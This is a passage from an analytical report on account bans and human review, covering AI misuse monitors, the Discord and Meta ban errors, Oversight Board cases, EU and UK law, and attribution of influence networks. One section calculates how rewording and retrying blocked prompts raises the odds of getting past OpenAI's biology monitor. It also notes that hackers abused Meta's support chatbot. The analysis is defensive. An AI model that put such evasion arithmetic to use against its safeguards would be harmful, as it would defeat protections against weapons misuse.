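Two reviews also miss more violators than one. The general reviewers clear 90 of the 900 violators, and the specialists clear another 81. That may be acceptable for spam. Where a single missed case could lead to a death, general reviewers should be able to pass a case to a specialist but not close it, or the software should send it straight to a specialist.

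Meta's reviewers can pass cases to specialists. Some cases then need experts from outside content moderation. Security staff can check whether an intruder was using the account, and lawyers can say whether the company is allowed or required to give a user's details to the police. It makes sense to involve them when their answer could change what the company does next, such as before it reports a threat to the police. Such a report also needs someone trained to judge the danger.

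### Biological and cyber misuse

AI companies need specialists for a different kind of case, where a user seems to want help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An AI service can withhold its own answer, an option that a social network usually lacks. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes monitors on all the company's products that use its most capable models. If a monitor's filters rate a reply as unsafe, the system blocks it and starts an automated review. People join the review "when needed", and OpenAI may suspend the account. On ChatGPT agent, a 2025 system that carries out tasks on the web, a flag stops the whole task and starts a second review, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*.

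Comparing the harm from each kind of mistake explains why blocking first and investigating later makes sense. Suppose a needless block does 1 unit of harm to a legitimate researcher, and a dangerous answer does 10,000 units. The system should then block a reply if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 0.01%. That is far too little evidence for closing an account. But once the system has blocked the reply, leaving the account open for a few hours is much less risky, so a specialist has time to read the user's earlier conversations.

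One of OpenAI's monitors blocked 98.7% of risky prompts in simulated tests, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. OpenAI built the monitor for its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, and its internal testers spent 1,000 hours identifying unsafe conversations. The figure doesn't cover users who reword a blocked request and try again, and OpenAI relied partly on human oversight for those cases.

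Users can greatly improve their chances of getting a blocked request past the monitor by rewording it and trying again. If each attempt had an independent 1.3% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 12% of the time, and 50 attempts about 48% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a user learns from each failure, but repeated attempts also leave a record. At these rates, a user would trigger about 76 blocks on average before the first success. A person who reviews the whole account should notice the repeated blocks long before then, unless the user spreads the attempts over many accounts.

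The 98.7% also doesn't show how often the monitor stops legitimate work. Suppose one biology conversation in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct. Both rates are invented, but serious attempts to build a weapon are surely rare compared with homework and ordinary research. So most of the people a biology specialist reviews will be students and scientists, and banning them automatically would be a serious mistake even if the monitor caught nearly every dangerous conversation.

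OpenAI's risk ratings have changed since that test. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* places both models below the "High" level, which for biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak as saying that ChatGPT agent was the first model the company treated as High for biology. OpenAI said it did this as a precaution and had no definitive proof that the model was that dangerous. The *GPT-5 System Card* gives the same rating to the reasoning version of GPT-5. A missed request on these models could do more damage than one on o3, so OpenAI has reason to send less certain cases to specialists.

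A biology specialist can recognise when a series of harmless-looking questions leads towards something dangerous, or when an alarming term is routine in vaccine research. A general reviewer may miss both. But the specialist can't tell from the text alone whether the user works in a laboratory, so the company may have to ask for evidence before deciding whether to ban the user.

Cyber cases depend even more on facts outside the conversation. A criminal and a security tester may ask for the same program to break into a server, and the difference is whether the server's owner has given permission. A security specialist can judge how dangerous the program is, but needs evidence such as a contract to confirm that permission.

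OpenAI now makes part of this decision in advance. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). For a later model, Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that only a group of testers would at first have access for advanced cyber work, and that more people doing defensive work would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

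If the company checks users before giving them access, a specialist who later reviews a flag doesn't have to first work out whether the user is a security professional. But approval can't show that every later request is legitimate. An approved tester may attack a system without permission, and an intruder who takes over the tester's account gets the same access. The specialist still has to review what the user did and, if it seems out of character, check who was logged in.

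## When should a person confirm a permanent account ban?

Discord says a member of its safety staff always looks at flagged content before the company takes any action, a protection that many banned users of other platforms want. Between May and July 2026, Discord still banned about 8,400 accounts over harmless pictures, and they stayed banned even after reviewers had cleared them.

### How Discord's review failed

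Discord expected its image matching to make some mistakes, so it intended a flag only to pause a user's uploads until the review. In a statement quoted by Windows Central, it blamed a single bug for turning the pause into a ban and keeping the ban in place after the review. The first fault alone would have locked innocent users out only until the review ended, but the second kept them banned even after they were cleared.

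Discord's support team counted about 8,200 mistakenly banned accounts up to early July and another 200 over the first weekend of that month. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* reports that the company's technical chief, Stanislav Vishnevskiy, put the first group at about 8,000. He said that only the 200 had posted grid-like images and that the others had posted different harmless pictures. The chessboard images in the headlines therefore account for only a small part of the failure.

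The small number of bans per day helps to explain why the bug lasted so long. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, and 8,200 bans over nine weeks is about 130 a day, which could easily go unnoticed in a chart of all bans. By Dellinger's account, the company noticed only after the 200 bans in one weekend. A daily count of cleared accounts that were still closed, which should always be zero, would have revealed the bug much sooner.

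Discord says it has reopened every affected account. Windows Central reports that a note other users attached to Discord's announcement on X disputes this. *Incident 1585* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the accounts as restored, but it relies on Discord's statement and one news report.

Discord's policy required a person to look first, but its software didn't enforce this. A safer design would prevent the system from banning anyone without a recorded review. The program that flags pictures would have permission only to place a temporary hold. The command that closes an account would require a record of who reviewed the case, what evidence they opened and what they decided. If a bug sent that command by mistake, it would fail, and the user would at worst be stuck with a hold.

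The hold should also end on a set date unless a person extends it. Otherwise a bug like Discord's could turn a temporary hold into a permanent ban by leaving it in place. If the queue is long, a violator may get back in when the hold expires, so reviewers should look at the most serious cases before that happens. A record shows only that somebody entered a decision, so the company still needs to test its reviewers with cases whose correct outcome is already known to find out whether they examined the evidence.

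Other incidents suggest that Discord's mass error was not a one-off. *Pinterest finally admits mass bans were a mistake* (Perez, 2025) reports that Pinterest blamed an "internal error" for wrongly deactivating accounts in 2025 and gave no details. In another incident at Discord, an announcement in the game Marvel Rivals set off the company's child-safety filters and caused a wave of false permanent bans. Discord offered those users three months of its paid subscription, as TechIssuesToday's *Discord apologizes for mass bans, offers Nitro as compensation* reports. When one fault causes thousands of bans, the company should find and lift them all without waiting for each user to appeal.

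### The Oversight Board's first ban case

Discord banned people who had done nothing wrong. By contrast, in the case of the journalist under the bullseye, the Oversight Board decided on 4 June 2026 that Meta was right to ban a user but took too long to do it. This was the first time the Board had reviewed a permanent ban.

Meta had closed the Instagram account in 2025 and sent the Board five of its posts. Two were the bullseye posts. A third called the journalist a "whore" and claimed, without evidence, that she had engaged in sexual activity with a public figure. The other two didn't involve her. One used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The other showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport, alleged that they belonged to a religious minority and called for their deportation. Meta had removed those two soon after they appeared and given the account a strike for each.

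The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew, who passed her complaints to internal teams twice. The first time, Meta removed the sexual accusation, added a strike and left both death threats online. The people who looked into that complaint missed the threats, perhaps because they judged a single post instead of the whole account. The second time, Meta identified the threats and closed the account, along with others belonging to the same man.

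The Board upheld the ban because it read the bullseyes as credible threats to shoot the journalist and as encouragement for others to do so. It found no sign that the threats were figurative, unlike those in some political slogans it has protected. The posts also added nothing to public debate. The man's large following counted against him because it made violence more likely. The journalist told the Board that the man had a history of violence and had stalked her offline. The Board found that her statement made the threats more credible, and it withheld some of the details for her safety. Meta might not have known these details when the posts went up, but the Board says the company could have asked her once she complained.

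His record made a milder penalty hard to defend. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. But these restrictions only prevented live broadcasts, so he could still publish ordinary posts. The Board doubts that such a penalty changes anyone's behaviour and suggests a read-only mode, in which users can see their accounts but can't post.

It also criticised the lack of any penalty for grave violations between the normal strike system and a permanent ban. It says a long temporary suspension may be enough if there are mitigating circumstances. Discord has tried something similar for ordinary violations. In Platformer's *Inside Discord's reform movement for banned users*, the company's policy director said a new warning system would give "people who have had a bad day the chance to change".

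Meta decides grave cases individually, using factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". The Board also criticizes these factors as so vague that two reviewers could reach opposite decisions on the same facts. It suspects that the lack of guidance helps explain why Meta missed the threats, and it wants more detailed criteria that still leave room for context. Without such criteria, having a second person review a ban may only replace one reviewer's opinion with another's.

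The Board also argues that the delay was unfair to the man himself, because earlier penalties might have taught him to stop. That would be a good argument for a user with a clean record, but it is harder to accept here because the Board itself found that he had ignored repeated warnings.

The decision ends with five principles for all social media companies:

1. Publish clear rules on permanent bans, including how many strikes lead to one and which violations need only a single offence.
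2. Give banned users detailed reasons, including any part that automation or a government request played, and let them see these reasons after losing the account.
3. Share information with other companies about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence.
4. Provide fair appeals in which users can explain themselves in writing, and prioritise human review in edge cases.
5. Report how many accounts the company closes, separating bans for a single violation from bans for strikes.

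The fourth principle is narrower than many banned users want. It concerns appeals, so it doesn't require a person to confirm a ban beforehand, and even on appeal the Board asks for human review to be prioritised only in "edge cases". The Board adds that this matters most where one violation is enough for a ban, because a mistake by the software then harms the user so much. But the Board doesn't define an edge case. If a company used the term for cases with middling scores, it would miss many of the people who most need a reviewer. A real abuse image in a hijacked account may get a score close to 1, even though the account's owner is innocent.

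### Meta's response and a second case

The Board treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations, which limits the pressure on Meta to act. Meta said it would evaluate the proposals before responding formally, according to LatestLY's *Meta Oversight Board Criticises Opaque Account Suspension Process*. Meta has since referred another ban to the Board, which announced the case on 2 December in *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026).

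Two users reported an Instagram account for hateful conduct. It had a racial slur in its name and had posted nothing except its profile picture, a historic photograph of Romania's wartime dictator saluting beside a leader of the Iron Guard, a fascist organisation. A human reviewer found that the picture broke Meta's rules on dangerous organisations. Meta then removed the picture, recorded a severe strike and permanently disabled the account. The user didn't appeal.

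Meta told the Board that it would have removed the same picture if someone had shared it as an ordinary post. Meta considered that, as a profile picture, it also indicated what the account was for. A reviewer therefore had to decide whether the picture was forbidden and whether it showed enough about the account's purpose to justify closing the account. Historical knowledge is enough for the first decision, but the second depends on the name, the description and anything else that reveals what the user meant to do. If a company asks its reviewers only about the picture and lets software choose the penalty, it can truthfully say that a person reviewed the case even though nobody considered whether to ban the account.

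### Who decides an appeal?

Meta's promises about human review concern what happens after a ban, so Meta could keep them and still let software impose every ban. In March 2026, in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) wrote that people would "continue to play a key role" in its most critical decisions, such as appeals of account disablement. This is weaker than its statement the same month, mentioned earlier, that people make the final decision on these appeals. Staff who train and audit the software could be said to play a key role even if none of them read a particular user's appeal.

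Camille Hanson and her husband, who run an English-teaching business from Portugal, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion in March, supposedly for fraud. Their appeal failed a week later, and Meta told them they couldn't request another review and would lose all their information. The Next Web, citing the New York Times, describes the appeal as automated. It also reports that more than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have a person review appeals, and that Meta has laid off staff who did that work.

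Meta's reply that older tools had imposed the disputed bans doesn't answer the complaint about who, or what, decided the appeals.

The Board heard similar stories in the more than 750 public comments on its pilot case. Many commenters said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Some said they had opened new accounts to pay for human support and still got no useful help. These comments can't show how often this happens, because the commenters chose to write in and nobody checked their claims. The speed of a reply is also weak evidence of whether a person reviewed the appeal, since a reviewer can read a simple appeal in seconds and a company can delay an automated reply for a week. Meta could settle the question by stating in each decision whether a person made it and keeping a record that auditors can check.

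Even a human appeal can be a poor check if the reviewer also made the original decision. SMEX (2026), a Lebanese digital-rights organisation that welcomed the Board's decision, wants Meta to forbid reviewers from judging appeals against their own decisions and to allow appeals for every kind of violation. Allowing all appeals would matter most to people accused of the most serious violations, because Meta currently makes exceptions to appeals for extreme safety concerns.

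### False child-abuse labels and hijacked accounts

Many of the commenters said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation although they had never posted anything like it. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts. Some may be lying, since an offender could say the same, but some mistakes are documented. After hackers seized her accounts, Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal regulator and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn. Nothing worked until the New York Times intervened, The Next Web reports.

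Besides the loss of the account, this accusation can damage a person's reputation and lead to a report to the authorities, as when Google reported a father. Few bans warrant a confirming review more strongly, but the reviewer needs the login records as well as the file, as Lauren Anderson's hijacked account showed.

Meta already has some of the evidence such a reviewer would need. In an early test, one of its new AI systems stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta says that by itself, each change would look harmless to a person. The company could run the same check before it bans anyone over uploaded material. If the signs of a takeover appeared shortly before the upload, Meta could remove the file, freeze the account and contact the owner at an address recorded before the takeover. Freezing the account stops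 the intruder as effectively as a ban, without punishing the owner for the intruder's crime.

Older contact details matter because support systems can fail too. In May, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts, according to The Next Web. A password reset through customer support is therefore weak evidence that the person now in control owns the account.

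### Three possible rules

The simplest rule is that a person confirms every permanent ban. Discord promises this for content that its matching software flags. Applying the rule on a platform as large as Meta's would be extremely expensive. Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts every year. One billion reviews of one minute each would take about 9,300 people working 1,800 hours a year. Two billion would take more than the roughly 15,000 reviewers Facebook had in 2023, and difficult cases need far longer than a minute.

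A narrower rule requires a person to confirm only certain bans. In *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review*, Skeadas, Ferentinos and other members of the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, say review should ideally be mandatory before a permanent ban on an "established, human-administered" account. Platforms could still ban scripted accounts in bulk, since one person can create hundreds of them a second. The rule could also cover all grave accusations and cases with disputed evidence, regardless of the account's age.

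The third option is to let software ban anyone and have a person decide appeals quickly. This is close to what the petitioners want and to what Meta says it does. It costs much less, but it makes innocent users do the work of correcting mistakes.

#### Mass spam accounts

Scripted spam is the best argument against reviewing every ban. If a script opens 100,000 accounts that all send the same link, a reviewer learns almost nothing from reading them one by one. She could check a small sample and approve a ban for the whole group. An innocent person banned with the group usually loses little and can appeal.

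Account age is an imperfect way to tell spammers from real people. Some commenters opened a new account after a ban and then lost that one too, because Meta forbids banned users from returning. If the first ban was a mistake, a rule based on account age would protect the new account less. Hijackers can also send spam from old accounts. Signs of automation, such as identical messages and thousands of accounts opened together, are better grounds for a bulk ban than age alone.

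For established accounts, the choice between review and appeal is harder. Suppose software selects 4,000 of them for a ban in one day and is wrong about 400. If wronged users appeal as often and as successfully as in the earlier example of 1,000 removals, 160 of the 400 will appeal and 128 will get their accounts back, leaving 272 banned. If a careful reviewer reads all 4,000 cases first and wrongly confirms 5% of the 400 mistakes, only 20 innocent users will be banned before any appeals.

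At ten minutes a case, reviewing every case takes about 667 hours. Reviewing only the appeals takes about 57, assuming that one violator in 20 also appeals. The company therefore spends roughly two and a half extra hours for each innocent user it spares. Someone with 20 years of photographs in an account would probably think that worthwhile. But if the reviewer also misses 10% of the real violators, she lets 360 of them keep their accounts. The cost rule in the previous section implies that whether full review is worthwhile depends on how much harm those people do. For the most dangerous accusations, the company could have a second person check the accounts that the first one clears.

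#### Urgent danger

When someone may be about to get hurt, leaving the account open until a reviewer is free is the worst option. An automatic ban and an automatic hold are both faster, but the company can lift a hold without having told an innocent user that the account is gone for good. Skeadas and colleagues also suggest considering temporary restrictions during both the review and any appeal.

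The hold has to stop what the person is doing. Pausing uploads suits a case of a suspected abuse image, but if someone sends threats, the platform also needs to block them from posting and messaging. Meta told the Board that it doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, so it would need to extend its tools on Instagram. The read-only mode that the Board proposed as a penalty could also serve as a hold.

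The man who threatened the journalist still posts on other companies' platforms, although to a much smaller audience. Neither a hold nor a ban prevents a physical attack, so a company shouldn't let the review of a ban delay a decision about warning the police.

The third rule has another weakness if a ban leads to deletion of the user's data. A successful appeal does little for someone like Hanson if the company has already erased her photographs, messages and customer contacts. A platform that relies on appeals should keep the data until the user has had a real chance to appeal, and let the user download whatever isn't illegal.

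#### Delay to victims

The journalist waited a long time because Meta failed to review either threat promptly when it appeared, not because a person had to confirm a ban. Her case shows why concern for victims leads some people to want fewer checks, but removing the need for a person's approval would have helped her only if the software had recognised the bullseyes. A rule that sends every spam account to a reviewer could have made her wait even longer by filling the queue.

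Victims need a quick way to reach a person. The Board proposes dedicated channels for people at high risk of violence, including journalists. With such a channel, the journalist might not have had to rely on her contacts inside Meta. But someone threatened by a former partner may not qualify, so the ordinary reporting tool also has to put death threats near the front of the queue.

When somebody reports an account for a threat, the platform should review the report quickly, and freeze the account immediately only if the post itself or other evidence supports the accusation. Freezing accounts because of a report alone would protect some victims, but it would also let a group silence a journalist by filing false reports against her.

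## What does the law require before or after a ban?

EU, British and US law do not generally require a person to approve a ban before a platform imposes it. Most legal protection comes afterwards, when the user can demand reasons or appeal. The best argument for requiring human review before a ban rests on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts important decisions made by software alone. Courts have only begun to apply it to online platforms.

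### A five-day restriction on X

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch entrepreneur and PhD student, posted on X about criticism of EU plans to scan private chats for child abuse images. X's software flagged the post as possible child exploitation and hid his account from search results. X didn't tell him, and he found out from other users. Five days later, after a further review, X decided the restriction was a mistake and lifted it, again without telling him, according to Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024), the district court where he sued.

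Mekić brought one case under the GDPR and another under the Digital Services Act, and the court ruled for him in both in July 2024 (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). He had asked for $1.87 for the days when he paid for a service he didn't fully get. As far as Leerssen (2024) knows, this claim led to the first award of damages under the Digital Services Act (*The DSA's first shadow banning case*).

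### Reasons, complaints and outside review in the EU

Four articles of the *Digital Services Act* (2022) of the European Parliament and Council of the EU matter most to a banned user. None of them requires a person to take part in the first decision.

Article 17 requires a company that hosts users' content to give reasons when it hides or removes a post, or closes an account, because of illegal content or a breach of its rules. According to the text quoted by the Court of Amsterdam (2024) in Mekić's second case, the company must explain the facts behind the decision, the law or rule it applied, and how the user can challenge it. It must also disclose whether software detected the content and whether it used software to make the decision. A notice like the one Jasmine Ault received, which said only that she had broken the rules, would not meet these requirements.

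X argued that it handles too many posts to be expected to send such explanations. The court rejected this because X had offered no evidence and because the Act places extra duties on large platforms. But the Act exempts deceptive commercial content sent in bulk, so a company need not write to the owner of 100,000 spam accounts. Companies must also submit their reasons for other suspensions to the public database mentioned earlier, as the Dutch government confirmed in answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

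Under Article 20, a user has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The Act requires human involvement at this stage. In the wording reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, "appropriately qualified staff" must supervise decisions on complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means". Software could still sort complaints or suggest an answer. The word "supervision" leaves some doubt about how closely a person must examine each case, but having someone check only monthly statistics would hardly satisfy the rule against solely automated decisions.

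Camille Hanson, the teacher who ran her business from Portugal, lost an appeal that The Next Web described as automated. If no person took part, Meta probably broke this rule. A user banned from an AI chatbot may have no such right, because Article 20 covers services that spread users' content to the public and exempts most small companies.

Article 21 lets the user take the dispute to a certified body outside the company. Users pay little or nothing, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. These bodies often disagree with platforms, as the earlier figures show, but they can't force a platform to reopen an account. The user can also go to court.

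Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable period. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), the platform must assess each case individually, considering the number of illegal posts, their share of everything the user posted, their gravity and, where possible, the user's intention. Ten illegal posts out of 20 are therefore much stronger grounds for suspension than ten out of 10,000. Intention is hard for software to judge, but the article doesn't require a person to judge it.

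The same article requires platforms to stop processing reports from people who repeatedly file clearly baseless ones, which gives a journalist some protection against false reports. The article doesn't govern most permanent bans, which companies impose under their own terms. The Act's introductory text lets companies take stricter measures over manifestly illegal content linked to serious crimes.

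### When software alone may decide

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

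If a ban significantly affects someone and no exception applies, it is unlawful unless a person makes the decision beforehand. The contract exception lets the company ban first and offer human review afterwards, but only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. Much therefore depends on what "necessary" means. A platform can argue that it couldn't keep its service safe without automatic bans. That argument is convincing for mass spam, but less so where an automatic hold would have stopped the harm just as well.

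The article is also stronger than its wording suggests, because the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held in 2023 that it is a prohibition in principle, which applies without anyone having to invoke it (see the law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*).

That judgment, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), is usually called SCHUFA, after a German credit agency that scored the probability that a person would pay their debts. Banks used the score to decide on loans. Although the bank had the final word, the court ruled that the score is itself a decision if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it, in the words of the order reprinted by Michalsons, a law firm. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, stresses that the ruling depends heavily on that finding.

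The judgment could apply directly to a platform that buys scores from another company and bans nearly everyone who scores highly. It is less clear how the judgment applies when the platform produces the score itself, since there is no third party. But the same concern arises if the platform's reviewers approve whatever the software recommends.

How often reviewers agree with the software is an unreliable test of whether they are checking its flags. A careful reviewer will confirm most flags if 98% of them are correct, but one who confirms almost all of them when only 8% are correct clearly isn't checking. A court would learn more from the test cases and review records described earlier.

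### What counts as human intervention

In Mekić's GDPR case, X argued that its decision wasn't automated because people had chosen the detection system's settings. Rechtbank Amsterdam rejected this argument, holding that human intervention requires a person to assess the restriction, have the authority to change it and consider all the relevant information. A reviewer who sees only a score, or who can't lift a ban, would not meet these requirements. The court's requirements resemble the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues proposed.

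In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to account closures. Uber had locked drivers out of its app over suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case, it ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain a fraud score the company kept on drivers.

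These cases also matter for what a user can find out. The GDPR gives people a right to useful information about the logic of automated decisions. Metikoš (2023), which cites the April 2023 appeal rulings, notes that it is unclear whether this right covers every automated decision or only those under Article 22. If it covers only those, a company could reduce the information it owes a user by adding a human reviewer, so the quality of the review would matter even more.

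### Which restrictions are significant

Rechtbank Amsterdam found the effect on Mekić significant because he used the account professionally and became harder to find. It also considered the possible consequences of an accusation of child abuse, including a report to the US clearing house NCMEC and trouble entering the United States. X denied that it had reported him, and the court did not find enough evidence that it had.

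In a Belgian case, Meta reduced the reach of a politician's Facebook page in 2021 after what it considered repeated violations. It also deleted posts and added warnings. The appeal court in Ghent, Hof van beroep Gent (2024), ruled that the reduced reach had a significant effect because it limited his ability to spread political messages. According to the summary by Stolle (2024), *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META*, the court found that the deletions and warnings did not have a significant effect.

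A permanent ban limits a user more than reduced reach does, so a politician or business owner who loses an account would probably meet this test, though someone who loses a week-old anonymous account might not. The Ghent court warned that its judgment doesn't automatically apply to other users.

Meta might have relied on the contract exception, since enforcing its rules helps keep users safe, but its defence failed because no person had intervened in the decision to reduce the reach of the politician's page and he had no way to contest that decision. The court ordered Meta to pay damages, partly for advertisements he had bought to reach his own followers.

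Neither ruling establishes that a person must always act first. Rechtbank Amsterdam expressly said that it did not blame X for restricting the account while X investigated. X's mistake was keeping Mekić uninformed, which also prevented him from objecting.

A day later, in the second case, another judge of the same court took a stricter view of the contract. X's terms let it stop paid services at any time for any reason, which the judge considered unfair to consumers. The judge accepted that fighting child abuse material can justify intervention, but Mekić's post contained none, so X had broken its agreement with him. A hold can therefore be acceptable under privacy law and still cost the company money if the flag was wrong. The sum was trivial for Mekić, but a business that loses thousands in bookings could claim much more on the same reasoning.

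### The 2026 proposal to change Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would list the situations in which companies may let software decide. It would also allow an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would weaken the argument that automatic bans are unnecessary whenever human review is possible. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

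The governments of the member states seem to have resisted the change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) went to their delegations on 20 February for discussion a week later. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the first compromise no longer included the change. This was only a negotiating position, and the European Parliament must also agree to any change. The proposals to amend the EU's AI Act moved separately and faster, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains, so their progress is weak evidence of what will happen to Article 22.

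### The United Kingdom, the United States and India

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to have a complaints procedure for users who were warned, suspended or banned over content the service considered illegal, and to take appropriate action if a complaint is justified. Ofcom's codes of practice describe how to comply, though a company may choose another way. For large or risky services, the codes recommend trained moderators with enough resources, and targets for the speed and accuracy of appeals. After a successful appeal, the service should restore the user's position as far as possible.

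Ofcom's codes do not require a person to confirm each ban. Where services match uploads against known child abuse images, Ofcom wants people to review an appropriate proportion of the matches, and its draft guidance on intimate images takes a similar approach. Reviewing only a sample doesn't protect an innocent user whose case falls outside it.

Britain has also relaxed its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, companies may generally let software make significant decisions if they inform the person affected and let them respond, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or political opinions. A decision counts as automated if no human was meaningfully involved in it, so adding a token reviewer doesn't remove these duties. But the Act clearly allows human review to take place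 after the decision.

Platforms in the United States have far more freedom. No general federal law entitles a banned user to reasons, an appeal or a human reviewer. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over their moderation, and the First Amendment limits how far the government can dictate what they publish. Courts have also usually let platforms rely on terms that give them broad rights to close accounts, like those the Amsterdam judge considered unfair.

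Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that would require large platforms to explain some of their moderation decisions. The Texas law would also require an appeal process. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent disputes over both laws back to lower courts without deciding whether the laws are constitutional. Neither law requires a person to confirm a ban before it takes effect.

India is one of the few other countries with a rule on human oversight of moderation software. Its 2021 rules require human oversight and periodic review of the tools that large social media companies use to find child abuse material. The requirement applies to the tools in general, so a company can comply without having a person confirm each ban.

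### Enforcement so far

Mekić's restriction lasted five days, but he was still in court over his data two and a half years later. The Amsterdam District Court had ordered X to pay €4,000 for each day it failed to hand over the information. X then released the notes from its internal moderation log with large parts blacked out. On 14 April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to give him extensive access, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026).

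ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026) reports that the appeal judges read the full notes themselves and rejected most of X's claims that the notes contained trade secrets. X could leave out employees' names and the exact times of automated actions. Access to such notes may be the best way for a user to check whether a person took part in a decision, since the platform otherwise holds all the evidence.

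Mekić also asked the Dutch consumer and market regulator to act against X, but it refused in March 2025. The responsible junior minister, van Bruggen (2026), told parliament in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak* that the regulator may consider its own action less necessary when a court is already handling a dispute. This saves public money but leaves one user to pursue a problem that may affect many others.

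In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram broke the Digital Services Act because users couldn't add explanations or evidence to their appeals. That is a serious defect when an account has been hijacked, as Lauren Anderson's was. The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. Ofcom's first fines under the Online Safety Act didn't concern wrongful bans either.

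### Is a human appeal enough?

Relying on appeals lets a platform act immediately and review only disputed cases. EU legislators largely accepted this approach when they required humans to be involved in handling complaints but not in making the first decisions.

Under the Digital Services Act, a ban stays in force while the user complains to the platform or takes the dispute to an outside body. The Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely way but sets no fixed deadline, and platforms may ignore the outside body's decision. If the platform takes two weeks and the outside body takes its normal 90 days, the user waits 104 days, in which a wedding photographer could lose most of a season.

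Courts can act sooner. While the Ghent case was pending, the politician obtained an interim order requiring Meta to lift the restriction or pay €1,000 an hour. But few people would hire a lawyer to recover an ordinary account.

Compensation doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a platform can wrongly ban someone and still follow the Digital Services Act's procedure by giving proper reasons, having a qualified person hear the appeal and reopening the account. The user might then have to rely on contract law to recover lost income. The Amsterdam ruling suggests this can work for consumers in the Netherlands, but a photographer using an account for business might not count as a consumer.

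The law would protect users with established accounts better if it required platforms to use a temporary hold until a person had reviewed the case, instead of only giving users a right to appeal. Article 22 may already require something close to this where an automatic ban isn't necessary. But the rulings on X and Meta concerned reduced visibility, so they leave open how courts would treat a permanent ban.

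## When is there enough evidence to say who is behind an account?

On 11 September 2025, several apparently independent news websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other. They belonged to a network of about 70 fake news sites, each paired with an account on X, and more than 250 other X accounts commenting on the stories. Somebody was using Claude to mass-produce the articles. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, and banned the Claude account, according to its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic couldn't confirm which customers had ordered the articles, and it found no evidence that a government had directed them.

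### What each claim requires

A threat attribution can include up to four claims, which become harder to prove further down this table:

| Claim | Useful evidence | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are linked | Shared devices, hosting, payment cards, posting times or text | Find matches among millions of accounts |
| One operator runs them | Logins, payments and instructions over time | Group the accounts and build a timeline |
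| A named group is responsible | Work documents, staff identities, company records, outside reporting | Search and translate the material |
| A state directed it | Orders, contracts, payments, outside intelligence | Sort the material for a person to judge |

The sites in the French network matched in many ways. The network's operators registered the domains within ten weeks and ran them all from one deployment. But matches can have innocent causes, since families share computers and campaigners post the same link on the same evening. An investigator has to ask how often unrelated accounts would match in the same way.

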